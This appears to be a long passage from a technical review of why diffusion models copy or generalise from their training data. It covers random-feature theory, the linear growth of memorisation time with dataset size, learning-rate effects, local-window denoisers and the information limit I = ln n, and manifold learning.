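They found that the more a condition reveals about the example, the fewer features the network needs before it copies. This fits what Gu and colleagues observed when they gave every CIFAR-10 image a unique label, although the labels carried no information about the images.

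As very wide networks grow, they predict the average of the examples matching a new condition more accurately, but the variation around that average shrinks towards zero. Kim and Lee call this "malign generalization" and observed it in U-Nets trained on faces. One U-Net, which enlarged 8-by-8-pixel pictures to 32 by 32, copied the original when given a training picture. For a new picture, it produced novel faces that fitted the picture but were nearly identical to one another. With 2-by-2-pixel pictures as the condition, the samples varied for both training and new pictures. The random-feature network without conditions has a similar defect when c is near zero, because it returns almost the same output, the overall average, for every new input.

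### Where the two calculations agree

The mixture denoiser stores examples in its centres and the random-feature network identifies them by their fingerprints, but the two models have nearly the same boundary. It is at M = 0.8n centres for the mixture denoiser and F = n features for the random-feature network. Each centre or feature has d trained weights, so the boundaries are at about 0.8 × n × d and n × d weights. They are even closer at low noise, where the mixture denoiser's boundary M* approaches n.

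The two models generalise for different reasons. A random-feature network with F below n generalises because it cannot fit its examples one by one. A mixture denoiser with 120 parts could store 120 of its 200 examples, but it generalises because storing them would give a higher loss. On the copying side of the boundary, both models can still represent the correct denoiser, but minimising the loss leads away from it. So being able to represent the real distribution does not prevent a network from copying.

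The random-feature network also needs far less data to avoid memorisation than the exact empirical score, for which the number of training examples n must grow exponentially with the data dimension d. George and Macris (2026), in *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score*, point out that n need grow only in proportion to d for this network, which is a much more plausible explanation of why image generators can work with ordinary amounts of data.

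If the boundary is at n × d = p, up to a constant, a network of fixed size should copy fewer images as the images get larger, with n × d staying constant. Gu and colleagues found roughly this when they shrank the images in CIFAR-10 and FFHQ. For images of a fixed size, n at the boundary should also rise in proportion to p. Gu and colleagues found something close to this when they widened their network, but the peaks that Pham and colleagues measured moved much less.

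The constant itself does not carry over to U-Nets. Gu and colleagues' default network had about 11 weights for every pixel value it reliably copied. But the network they trained with a unique label for each image mostly produced copies, even though its training set held nearly three pixel values per weight. Photographs, unlike Gaussian noise, are compressible, so a network can store them in fewer weights than they have pixel values. A U-Net also applies the same filters at every position, while neither of the solvable models shares weights.

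## How training time moves the boundary

The solvable models in the previous section describe networks trained until the loss stops falling. Real training runs usually stop much earlier, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that the stopping point can determine whether a network copies. They describe two times, both counted in training steps τ. The generalisation time is when good samples first appear, and the memorisation time is when copies begin to appear.

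### Two times in one training run

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA dataset. They shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and converted them to greyscale, so d = 1,024. Most runs used a network with 4 million parameters and stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. At 40 points in each run they generated 10,000 images, computed FID against test photographs, and counted copies with the ratio test at the usual threshold of 1/3.

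FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images n, and then stayed roughly flat. The copy fraction stayed at zero for longer and began to rise later when n was larger. Bonnaire and colleagues divided each copy fraction by its final value and plotted it against τ/n, where τ is the number of training steps. The curves for different n overlapped, and all of them rose at about τ/n = 300, so the memorisation time of this network is about 300n steps.

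With 1,024 training images, copying should begin after about 307,000 steps. At 190,000 steps, none of the network's images were copies, and at 1.62 million steps, 47.2% were. With 32,768 images, copying should begin after about 9.8 million steps. The run on that many images lasted 11 million steps, and its training and test losses were still close together at the end.

The two times are equal when 300n = 100,000, or n ≈ 330. With fewer images, copying starts before the samples are good, so no stopping point gives good new faces. With more images, there is a window between the two times that widens linearly with n.

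The final copy fraction varied with n, so dividing by it removes that difference between the runs. The linear law therefore describes when copying starts but not how much copying follows.

### Wider networks are faster at both

The published version of the study covers five network sizes, from 0.26 to 16 million parameters, which Bonnaire and colleagues obtained by changing the width W of the U-Net. Wider networks produced good faces sooner and also copied sooner. The generalisation time was about 3,000,000/W steps, and the memorisation time was proportional to n/W. With the figure of 300n steps at width 32, these rules give the following times:

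| Width | Parameters (millions) | Generalisation time (steps) | Memorisation time (steps) | Window for n = 1,024 (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 188,000 | 600n | 188,000–614,000 |
| 32 | 4 | 94,000 | 300n | 94,000–307,000 |
| 64 | 16 | 47,000 | 150n | 47,000–154,000 |

The ratio of the two times does not depend on width, so the times are equal at about 310 images in all three rows. Increasing p sixteenfold does not move this crossing point, although it makes the window shorter in steps. The rule failed for the smallest network, with 0.26 million parameters, and Bonnaire and colleagues leave a wider range of sizes to future work.

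### Three regions and a moving line

Bonnaire and colleagues distinguish three regions on a chart of the number of training examples, n, against the number of parameters, p. When n is very small, the network is already copying by the time its samples are good. When n is above the architectural limit n*(p), the network cannot represent the empirical score of so many examples, so it does not copy however long it trains. Between these two regions, the network can copy, but it generalises if training stops after its samples become good and before copying begins. They call this dynamical regularisation because the course of training, rather than the network's size, holds back the copying.

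The boundary for a given training time is the smallest training set size n that gave no copies. It was measured at 1, 3 and 8 times the generalisation time, and it moved to larger n each time. If copying starts at 300n steps for width 32, the boundary at that width should be at roughly 310, 940 and 2,500 images. Each measured line rises with network size p and then levels off, and with longer training it levels off at a larger p. This would happen if the smaller networks had already reached their architectural limit while the larger ones were still limited by time.

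Any boundary on this chart therefore needs a stated training time. With unlimited training, the boundary should settle at n*(p). Bonnaire and colleagues estimate n*(p) from the largest n that still produced copies, and report that this value had stopped changing by 2 million steps. However, this check can miss copying that starts later. At width 32, the memorisation time reaches 2 million steps at about 6,700 images, so a network trained on 10,000 images would show no copies by then even if it could eventually make them. The estimate is reliable only where n*(p) is well below the number of images at which the memorisation time reaches 2 million steps.

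### Why copying takes longer with more data

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues used the random-feature network, in which a frozen random layer turns an input into F features and trained weights combine them. They followed the network through training, whereas George and colleagues had calculated its errors only at the end.

The loss of this network is quadratic in the trained weights, so it is shaped like a bowl with F principal axes. Gradient descent moves along each axis independently. On an axis with curvature λ, the distance to the bottom shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to λ, so the weights converge sooner along steeper axes. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of an F × F matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of features, averaged over the training examples and the noise.

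Each feature is a linear function of the input plus a remainder that acts as random noise. These parts produce two groups of eigenvalues.

1. The linear parts of all examples lie along the same d directions, which the frozen layer fixes. Every example contributes to them, so averaging over n examples leaves their curvature at about μ²F/d, where μ measures the strength of the linear part. This value does not depend on n.

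2. The remainders of one example form a list of F numbers that works like a fingerprint. If their typical size is v, the squared length of the list is v²F. The average over the training set gives each fingerprint a weight of 1/n, so its curvature is about v²F/n. When F is much larger than n, the fingerprints of different examples are nearly perpendicular, and each has an axis almost to itself.

3. The network divides its output by √F, which slows training by a factor of F and cancels the F in both curvatures. The fast axes then take a time that does not depend on n or F, and the slow axes take a time proportional to n/d.

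Learning along the d fast axes gives the network the correct denoiser, which is linear for Gaussian data. These axes are nearly the same for every large dataset drawn from the same source. The n slow axes depend on the particular training examples, and learning along them makes the network copy those examples. The other F − n − d axes affect neither the training loss nor the test loss.

The fingerprints are not exactly perpendicular, which spreads the slow curvatures over a range. Its lower edge is

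λ_min = s² + v²(√(F/n) − 1)²

where s² is a small contribution from the part of each feature that changes with every draw of noise. For F much larger than n, the edge is close to v²F/n, and the memorisation time grows in proportion to n. Nearer to F it grows faster. Ignoring s², doubling n from 4d to 8d multiplies the memorisation time by 2.03 when F = 10,000d and by 2.7 when F = 64d. As n approaches F, only s² is left, and at low noise it is tiny. The linear law therefore applies to networks far larger than they need to be, and copying should come later than it predicts as n approaches the architectural limit.

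With the tanh function that Bonnaire and colleagues use, F = 64d, n = 8d and little noise, the formulas give slow eigenvalues between about 0.1 and 0.4 and fast ones between about 10 and 45. Training along even the quickest of the slow axes therefore takes about 25 times as long as along the slowest of the fast ones.

The calculation reproduces the growth with n and the width-independent crossing, but because F cancels, it does not reproduce the finding that wider U-Nets reach both times sooner. It also assumes Gaussian-like data, for which a linear denoiser does well, while a good denoiser for faces has to be strongly nonlinear. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) extends the eigenvalue argument with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The matrix can be defined for any network design, but it stays constant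 during training only in a special regime, so the paper also measures it outside that regime.

### Is it only repetition?

A simpler possible explanation for the linear law is that a network copies an image once it has trained on it often enough. The main experiments used batches of 512 images, so after 300n steps the network has processed each image 300 × 512, or about 154,000, times for every n above 512.

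Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set in every step, with n between 128 and 512, so every network trained on each of its images once per step. The memorisation time still grew in proportion to n, so an image in the set of 512 needed about four times as many repetitions as one in the set of 128. The eigenvalue argument gives the same result, because each step follows the average slope over all examples, and one image's fingerprint makes up only 1/n of that average.

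The face experiment covers only a fourfold range of n, around the point where the two times cross. A second set of full-batch runs goes up to n = 4,096, but uses synthetic data (a mixture of two Gaussians in 8 dimensions) and a network of 102,024 parameters. The memorisation time again grew linearly with n. The growth was also linear with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size separately and is used by most practitioners for diffusion models, although both times came after far fewer steps.

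### Networks with half a billion parameters

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) independently reached the same conclusion with much larger networks in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, using Adam for 262,144 steps on every dataset. Training and test losses fell together at first, then separated at a step that grew roughly in proportion to the number of training images. At the end of training, all the samples were copies for the smaller sets, compared with 1% for the largest.

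The network trained on 16,384 images had about 30,000 parameters per image. When Favero and colleagues stopped its training at the memorisation time, it made no copies and reached an FID of 5.4, a good score for CIFAR-10. Its FID had fallen steadily until then, and rose when training continued. The network could therefore produce good new images despite its high ratio of parameters to data.

Stable Diffusion showed the same order of events when it was trained further on 8,192 captioned images. After 8,192 steps, or 16 passes through the set, the generated images were about as similar to the training images as the training images were to one another. After 512 passes the similarity had doubled, and some samples were plain copies.

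Language data gave the same pattern. Favero and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a text, using a transformer with about 165 million parameters. The training sets held between 64 and 1,024 Wikipedia passages, each 256 characters long. The model first got better at predicting unseen text, and later began to reproduce its training passages. The memorisation time was again proportional to n.

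These sets are tiny for language modelling, but *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) fits the same law to image diffusion transformers and GPT-style next-token models. The memorisation time grew as n to the power 1.0 to 1.1. A larger GPT model copied sooner than a smaller one, and at equal n the small diffusion transformer copied later than the small GPT model.

### A grammar with known rules

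For photographs, FID is only a rough guide to whether the network has learned the real distribution, so Favero and colleagues also used an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model, whose rules they knew. Each string starts as one of 16 symbols. In each round, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, so after three rounds the string has eight. Each symbol has four possible replacements, and building a string takes seven replacements, which gives 16 × 4⁷ = 262,144 valid strings.

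Learning the rules at level ℓ, counted from the bottom, takes about v × m^(ℓ+1) examples, where v is the number of symbols and m the number of replacements. For this grammar, that is 256 examples for the lowest level, 1,024 for the next and 4,096 for the top. The number of training steps needed is proportional to the same quantity, so the time to generalise depends on how complicated the data are, not on how many examples the network has.

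The networks had about 400 million parameters. A network trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only once it was copying them. With 16,384 training strings, the network produced mostly valid new strings after about 4,000 steps, well before copying began, and the share of invalid ones fell below 15%. Later samples used the rules about equally often, as in the real distribution.

A longer grammar, with five levels and strings of 32 symbols, shows what happens between these two cases. The network needs about 140, 430, 1,300, 3,900 and 11,700 examples to learn the levels, from lowest to highest, and Favero and colleagues trained it on 1,024. It learned the lowest two levels early in training, one after the other. Its errors at the top two levels became small only when it began to copy the training data. Before that, its strings were new and locally correct but did not follow the grammar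 as a whole. No stopping point would have produced strings that were both new and fully correct.

Two networks trained on disjoint sets of strings from this longer grammar also gave nearly the same output until they began copying, even though neither had learned the deeper rules. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the real distribution.

Favero and colleagues draw their phase diagram with training time and n as its axes. The network generalises partially at short training times and memorises at long ones. Between these regions is a wedge where it generalises fully, which exists only when n is large enough for the network to learn every level.

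Copying in such grammars starts gradually. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) defines a training string's memorisation time as the first step at which it appears among the samples. Networks reproduced fragments of training strings before any complete copy appeared, so memorisation may start somewhat before the copy fraction rises above zero. The window before copying was also shorter for larger networks, up to a certain size, as in the faces experiment.

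### Learning rates too large for copying

Like early stopping, a large learning rate can keep a network away from the minimum of its loss. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion, Biau and Boyer, 2025) studies the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. According to Marion and Wu's summary in their later paper, gradient descent with a large learning rate can settle only in a flat part of the loss surface, and the minimum that corresponds to copying is usually sharp.

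Gradient descent with learning rate η can stay only at minima with a curvature below 2/η. In the simplest case, the loss is λw²/2, with a single weight w and curvature λ. Its slope is λw, so one step changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If ηλ is above 2, each step takes w past the minimum to a point further away on the other side, and the steps keep growing. The empirical score is very steep at low noise, and a network that reproduces it tends to be at a point of high curvature, where small changes in the weights change the loss a lot.

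Unlike the protection from early stopping, this limit remains however long training continues. It can also apply to a network large enough to copy its training data, which the architectural limit cannot. The same network trained on the same data could copy at a small learning rate and never copy at a large one, so n*(p) describes what a network can represent, and the training procedure may still prevent the network from learning some of it.

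Marion and Wu's experiments support only part of this. Raising the learning rate made copying start later than one would expect from the larger steps alone, and it improved the best samples. But copying still began, even at a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down. The benefits also appeared during training, whereas the argument concerns only where training ends up. Marion and Wu trained with Adam, for which the limit of 2/η does not hold in its simple form.

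### Larger networks copy sooner and draw better

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets of 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and also varied the batch size and learning rate. They defined memorisation time as the step at which the test loss begins to separate from the training loss, and measured fidelity as the smallest distance between generated and real images before that step.

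More training data improved fidelity and delayed copying in proportion to the number of examples, n. Larger networks copied sooner but also had better fidelity. In the classical picture, the ratio of capacity to data controls generalisation, so adding parameters should have the opposite effect to adding data. It did for the time at which copying began, but both changes improved fidelity.

More data also slowed copying in a way that the linear law does not cover. When Marion and Wu plotted their results against a rescaled time that corrects for n, the copy fraction still rose more slowly for larger sets once copying had begun. In the sweep by Gu and colleagues, copying declined as n grew even though every image came up equally often. Marion and Wu's result favours the explanation that heavy copying takes disproportionately longer with more data. However, a network close to its architectural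 limit might behave the same way, so the result does not exclude that cause.

With batches of 16 to 128 images, the memorisation time was inversely proportional to the batch size, so copying began after about the same number of passes through the data for every batch size. This is harder to reconcile with the eigenvalue argument, which implies that the batch size should not affect the memorisation time. In a training set of n images, a given image appears in a share B/n of the batches of size B and accounts for 1/B of each step it appears in, so its average contribution per step is 1/n whatever the batch size. If Marion and Wu's rule held up to the full training set, the memorisation time would not depend on n, but the control by Bonnaire and colleagues contradicts that.

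The two results probably apply to different ranges of batch size. Adam may account for part of the difference, because its effective steps are shorter when small batches make the gradient noisy. Until someone varies n and the batch size together over a wide range, repetition remains a plausible part of the explanation for ordinary small-batch training.

FID was of little use for locating the memorisation time, because it barely differed between training and test images and because it fell, rose and fell again during training. Marion and Wu point out that the FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues have the same shape, most clearly at 1,024 images. They suspected that the network learns some noise levels earlier than others, but they found no pattern when they split the loss by noise level, and the effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet. When FID follows this shape, anyone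 who stops training at its first rise may stop well before copying begins. The second fall need not mean better new images, because copying itself lowers FID.

### Is the question largely resolved?

Marion and Wu argue that the linear law and early stopping largely explain why large diffusion models do not copy, and that researchers should now study what networks learn before copying begins. The capacity account, in which networks do not copy because they are too small for their data, competes with this one only if both address the same question. They could address why a training run of ordinary length ends without copying, or whether the network would copy if training continued indefinitely.

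The evidence for the time account is strong on the first question. The linear law holds for U-Nets from 1 to 500 million parameters, for two kinds of text model, for an artificial grammar and for a network that theorists can solve. It also implies that copying starts very late for large training sets. If the 4-million-parameter network of Bonnaire and colleagues trained on a million faces, copying would begin after about 300 million steps. Their runs took about 50 hours per 2 million steps on two GPUs, so reaching that point would take about ten months.

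The evidence is weakest for large training sets. Marion and Wu's largest set had 16,384 images, and commercial image generators train on more than 100,000 times as many. They chose small sets because it is hard to find a setting that gives both good images and eventual copying without too much computation, and they call the extension of their results to practical sizes a conjecture.

Capacity also matters more at that scale than their account suggests. They write that commonly used networks have the capacity to memorise their training data. But a network with a billion 32-bit weights can hold at most 32 billion bits, which for two billion images is 16 bits per image. That is far too little to reproduce them all, so no amount of training would make such a network copy its whole training set. Capacity and training time both help explain the behaviour of the largest generators, but the training-time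 explanation is needed only in the middle region, where the network could store the data but does not.

There is much less evidence on the second question. In the random-feature network the architectural limit is at n = F, but for U-Nets it has been estimated only for small networks on small images. The 2/η limit also implies that where training ends depends on the learning rate as well as on n and p. In *Generative AI in Turbulence*, a review for physicists, Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026) accept the account with two training times, but they list why oversized networks learn a smooth distribution first as one of the field's major open problems.

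Under both accounts, a large model can still copy some of its training images. The linear law treats all training examples alike, but an image that appears k times in the training set has k times the weight in the average slope. By the eigenvalue argument, the curvature along its fingerprint is k times as large, and the network learns it k times sooner. The network would then copy an image that occurs 1,000 times among a billion about as early as one that occurs once among a million. This may partly explain why Stable Diffusion reproduces some of its training images, although its training set as a whole is far too large to copy.

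## How architecture and data structure set the boundary

Most experiments on training time kept the network's design fixed. Marion and Wu used only U-Nets because it is hard to compare designs in a controlled way. Levine and Weiss kept the data fixed, at 1,000 faces from CelebA, and changed small details of a U-Net, such as the number of pooling layers. These layers shrink the image so that later filters cover more of it. Their standard network, with three pooling layers, generated fairly realistic new faces. With four, it mostly reproduced training faces, and with two, it generated distorted faces.

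Changing the number of pooling layers can also change the parameter count p, but two of Levine and Weiss's other comparisons left p unchanged. In one, they made the filters treat the left edge of the picture as adjoining the right, and the samples no longer had features in their proper places. The other used a random-feature network that raises each of its 1,024 weighted sums to the power k. The number of trained weights is the same for k = 3, 9 and 27, but Levine and Weiss report copies only for k = 27, where some samples closely resembled training faces and others were new.

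Comparing finished samples does not fully separate the effects of architecture and training time, so theorists have calculated how a denoiser behaves at the best solution its architecture allows.

### When a sample commits to one training image

The exact memorising denoiser has no restrictions and uses every pixel of the noisy image. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) calculated when a sample generated with it starts to converge on a single training example. At first the sample is almost pure noise. It then settles into a broad class, such as pandas or seashores, at about the point where the noise becomes weaker than the variation along the data's main direction. After a later point, the collapse time, it moves towards one particular training image.

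They find the collapse time by comparing volumes. At noise level σ, the noisy versions of one training example fill a region with a volume proportional to σ^d. If the n regions do not overlap, their total volume is n times as large. Suppose the real data are Gaussian with standard deviation s in each of the d values. Noisy real examples then fill a volume proportional to (s² + σ²)^(d/2), with the same constant. At high noise, the n regions overlap and cover this whole volume, so the denoiser behaves as if it had the real distribution. They stop covering it when the two volumes are equal:

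n σ^d = (s² + σ²)^(d/2), which gives σ_c = s / √(n^(2/d) − 1)

Biroli and colleagues express the result as a diffusion time, which corresponds to the noise level σ_c. For CIFAR-10-sized pictures, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, σ_c is about 11.9s, so sampling settles on a training image while the noise is still about twelve times as strong as the picture. With a billion examples, σ_c is 8.6s. Delaying the collapse until the noise is only as strong as the picture would take 2^1536 examples, a number with 463 digits. This is why n must grow exponentially with d.

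Pixels in real pictures are not independent, so for real data Biroli and colleagues replace the volumes with entropies, which measure how widely a distribution spreads. They tested this criterion on U-Nets trained on only 2,000 ImageNet pictures or 200 LSUN pictures, because with larger sets the networks could not reproduce the steep empirical score at low noise. They stopped generation partway, continued twice from the same point with different random noise, and recorded how often both runs ended at the same training image. The noise level at which the two runs began to end at the same image agreed well with the prediction. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same three stages in models of discrete data.

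If Gaussian data vary in only k directions, k replaces d in the formula. With k = 10 and 50,000 examples, σ_c falls from 11.9s to 0.36s, so collapse starts later in generation. The sample still collapses onto a training example, because generation continues to zero noise.

### Networks that use a small window

In a convolutional network, unlike in the exact memorising denoiser, each output pixel depends only on a window of the input around it, and the same filters apply at every position. Kamb and Ganguli study these two constraints in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. A network whose window is smaller than the image cannot represent the exact memorising denoiser, however many filters it has, because extra filters increase p without widening the window.

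Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser under each restriction. If only the window is limited, the output at pixel u is

D(x) at u = Σᵢ wᵢ(u) × (value of training image xᵢ at u)

The weights are the same softmax as before, but the distance between x and xᵢ now covers only the window around u. Different parts of the picture can therefore converge to different training images. If the filters also treat all positions alike, the sum runs over every patch of every training image, so a patch from the top left can appear at the bottom right. If the filters treat all positions alike but the window is as large as the image, the denoiser can only make shifted copies of training images.

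They prove that when generation finishes, every pixel has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 × 3 pixels. The exact memorising denoiser can generate only those two images. The restricted denoiser can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. If the picture's edges wrap around, horizontal stripes satisfy this rule whenever every stripe is at least two pixels thick. A picture with 32 rows allows about 4.9 million such striped patterns, and other kinds of pattern also satisfy the rule.

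To compare this theory with trained networks, Kamb and Ganguli first measured the networks' window size at each noise level. It shrinks during generation, from most of the picture to less than about five pixels across. They then ran the formula and the network from the same starting noise and compared the two pictures using r², the share of the variation between pixels in one picture that the other accounts for. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96 for two convolutional designs on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. The theory needs no training, but its window sizes come from the networks whose output it predicts.

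The formula reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing ensures that the trousers have two legs.

The theory's predictions matched the outputs of a U-Net with attention, which can combine information from any two positions, less closely. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact memorising denoiser. In many cases the network seemed to have turned the patchwork predicted by the theory into a recognisable object.

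### The information limit

Hunt and colleagues extended this theory to any restriction on the information used to estimate each pixel. When a denoiser sees only a window around each pixel, its estimate is a weighted average of pixels from the training images. Each weight is the probability that the noisy patch in the window came from that training image. If all the weight falls on one image, the output is a copy of that image's pixel.

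The deciding quantity is the mutual information I, which measures how much a noisy patch reveals, on average, about the clean image behind it. Before the denoiser uses the patch, all n training images are equally likely, and the uncertainty is ln n. Hunt and colleagues prove that the remaining uncertainty is

ln n − I if I is less than ln n, and 0 otherwise

The boundary between generalising and memorising is therefore at I = ln n. For n = 50,000 this is 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one image. If a patch carries 12 bits, 3.6 bits of uncertainty remain, and the output averages about 12 training images. If it carries 16 bits, the output comes from a single image. The result holds for a wide range of data distributions, but it is exact only when ln n and the number of values in the patch are both large. When the patch is the whole image, the result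 becomes the collapse criterion that Biroli and colleagues conjectured for general data.

A larger patch carries more information and noise removes some, so every noise level has a critical patch size. For independent Gaussian pixels, a patch of L × L pixels carries (L²/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats. Setting this equal to ln n gives

L_c = √(2 ln n / ln(1 + s²/σ²))

For greyscale pictures with s = 1, the critical widths in pixels are:

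| Noise σ | n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 47 | 65 |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

A denoiser with a fixed window of 14 pixels and 50,000 examples would start to memorise once the noise fell below about 3. To keep generalising, it has to narrow its window during generation, as the trained convolutional networks did. More data helps only slowly, because the width of the critical patch grows with the square root of ln n, so going from 50,000 examples to a billion widens it by 38%. The critical patch is larger for photographs than in the table, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones.

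Windows well below the critical size also hurt performance. In one test at σ = 1, a 5-pixel window gave similarly poor results on a training image and a test image. A 7-pixel window, just below the critical size, worked best on the test image. At 15 pixels, the denoiser restored the training image perfectly but failed on the test image.

Hunt and colleagues checked the boundary by computing the remaining uncertainty directly for 5 × 5 patches, with between 256 and 16,384 examples. They used two artificial distributions and two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. As the noise fell, the information gained from the patch rose along the predicted curve and then levelled off at ln n. The exact mutual information is unknown for the photographs, so they compared those measurements with an upper bound computed from the pixel covariance alone. This check is less strict than the one on artificial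 data, although the bound was close to the measurements.

### How much data larger pictures need

A window below the critical size prevents copying, but it must also be wide enough to remove noise well. The necessary width depends on how strongly pixels are related at different distances. In natural images, variation at spatial frequency f has power roughly proportional to 1/f^(2−ε), with ε typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Fine detail has less power, so noise hides it first. Hunt and colleagues define the spectral scale as the size of the details whose power equals that of the noise. A good local denoiser needs a window at least about this wide.

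The spectral scale grows as σ^(2/(2−ε)), while the critical patch size at high noise grows as σ√(ln n). If ε = 0, both grow in proportion to σ, and a dataset that is large enough for small pictures is also large enough for big ones. If ε is positive, the spectral scale grows slightly faster, and for pictures L pixels wide the data must satisfy

ln n proportional to L^ε

If 50,000 examples were just enough for pictures 32 pixels wide, then with ε = 0.1, pictures 1,024 pixels wide would require about 4.4 million, because ln n would rise by a factor of 1.41, to 15.3. For the exact memorising denoiser, ln n would have to rise in proportion to the number of pixels, by a factor of 1,024.

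At the upper end of the range, ε = 0.3, the same calculation gives about 20 trillion examples, more than any collection of pictures holds. Hunt and colleagues call the dependence very weak, but a small change in ln n is a large change in n. The constants depend on the data. Hunt and colleagues found that the two scales stayed close together in small pictures of faces, CIFAR-10 objects and digits, but it is not known whether they stay close in pictures a thousand pixels wide.

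### The match with networks early in training

Hunt and colleagues also compared their theory with networks that have no built-in limit on the window. They trained U-Nets with attention, and diffusion transformers, which cut the picture into tiles and use attention to combine them. Each network trained on 10,000 images for 400 epochs. This time they chose the window sizes by testing the formula on about 2,000 held-out images, so the networks played no part in the choice. The median r² between formula and network was:

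| Data | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | U-Net, 30 epochs | U-Net, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| MNIST digits | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.800 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.916 |

Transformers can use the whole image from the start, so their architecture does not explain why they first behave like local denoisers. The cause must lie in the data, the course of training or both. Levine and Weiss argue that the statistics of the data are not enough to explain why networks generate new images, because they trained all their U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and only some copied them.

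The high r² values don't guarantee that the pictures' details are right, because broad areas of colour account for much of the variation between pixels. Hunt and colleagues say that the change between early and late training looks larger to the eye than it does in the r² values. They also had to average the weights from several epochs to get stable pictures early in training.

### Does a patchwork count as generalising?

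A patchwork, like the bedroom mosaics that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found, can pass novelty tests that compare whole pictures. It can also pass the test with disjoint training sets. Hunt and colleagues split the data into two sets with no image in common. For each set, they used the formula, a U-Net and a transformer to make pictures from the same noise, and all six pictures were very similar. Below the critical patch size, the output is an average over many patches and hardly depends on which examples are in the set.

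The case is less clear at very low noise, where the critical patch shrinks towards nothing and even a window a few pixels wide eventually locks onto single training patches. This is why, in the theorem of Kamb and Ganguli, each final pixel is an exact copy of the centre of some training patch. But a large collection contains so many similar patches of that size that such copying reveals little about any one picture. A network that locked onto patches half the width of the picture, by contrast, would reproduce recognisable parts of its training data.

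Fidelity is the bigger problem. Levine and Weiss state as a theorem that the distribution generated by a network with a limited window depends only on the distribution of patches. Two collections of pictures with the same patches would therefore lead to the same samples, even if one showed trousers with two legs and the other trousers with three. A patchwork network has learned the local rules of pictures but not the global ones, much like the networks of Favero and colleagues that had learned only the lower levels of a grammar. By Marion and Wu's definition, its output is novel but has only part of the fidelity that generalising requires.

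Later in training, r² fell for every dataset and both designs. Over the same period, the samples that Hunt and colleagues show became more coherent, with the parts of a face fitting together better. Networks trained on disjoint sets also still produced similar pictures, which would have started to differ if the networks had begun to copy. The fall in r² therefore seems to reflect better generalising, which the local theory does not describe. This evidence is limited to sample pictures, and the networks trained for only 400 epochs, a hundredth as long as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, so it does not show when they would start to copy.

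The boundary I = ln n therefore applies to denoisers with a given window. It contains neither the parameter count p nor the training time τ, although both could affect how wide a window a real network uses. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other effects of design and training, such as a preference for linear functions.

### Learning the surface before the points

Coherent pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. A common assumption, the manifold hypothesis, is that they lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show that at low noise, the score contains much more information about where this surface is than about how the data are spread over it. Close to the surface, the log-density of noisy data is approximately

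−(distance to the surface)² / 2σ² + log p(nearest point on the surface)

plus terms for the surface's curvature and a constant. The first part grows as 1/σ² when the noise falls, while the second, which holds the real distribution p, does not grow.

If the data lie on a circle and the noise level σ is 0.01, the score towards the circle at a point 0.01 away is 0.01/0.0001 = 100. If the density doubles over one unit of length along the circle, the score in that direction is about 0.7. An error of 1 in the learned score would shift samples off the circle by about 0.0001, too little to see, but it could reverse the score's direction along the circle. Li and colleagues prove that samples land on the data surface as long as the error grows more slowly than 1/σ² as σ shrinks, whereas recovering the real distribution requires an error that shrinks to zero.

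This helps explain how an imperfect network can draw realistic pictures, but not why the pictures are new. With an inaccurate score, the samples may be spread over the surface in any way, and they could all sit on the n training examples, which also lie on the surface. The theory also assumes the score of the real distribution and does not directly describe a network that is fitting n examples.

*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats novelty as a question of whether samples come close to every part of the surface. Copies do this badly because n examples on a k-dimensional surface are about n^(−1/k) of its width apart, or about a third of the width for 50,000 examples and k = 10. The paper proves that a network with a coarse estimate of the score can still cover the surface finely without memorising the examples. If the data are smooth enough,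 the network learns a distribution that covers the surface with an error that shrinks at about n^(−1/2), and this exponent does not get worse as the number of dimensions grows. The learned distribution can differ from the real one, so rare kinds of picture may come up too often or too seldom.

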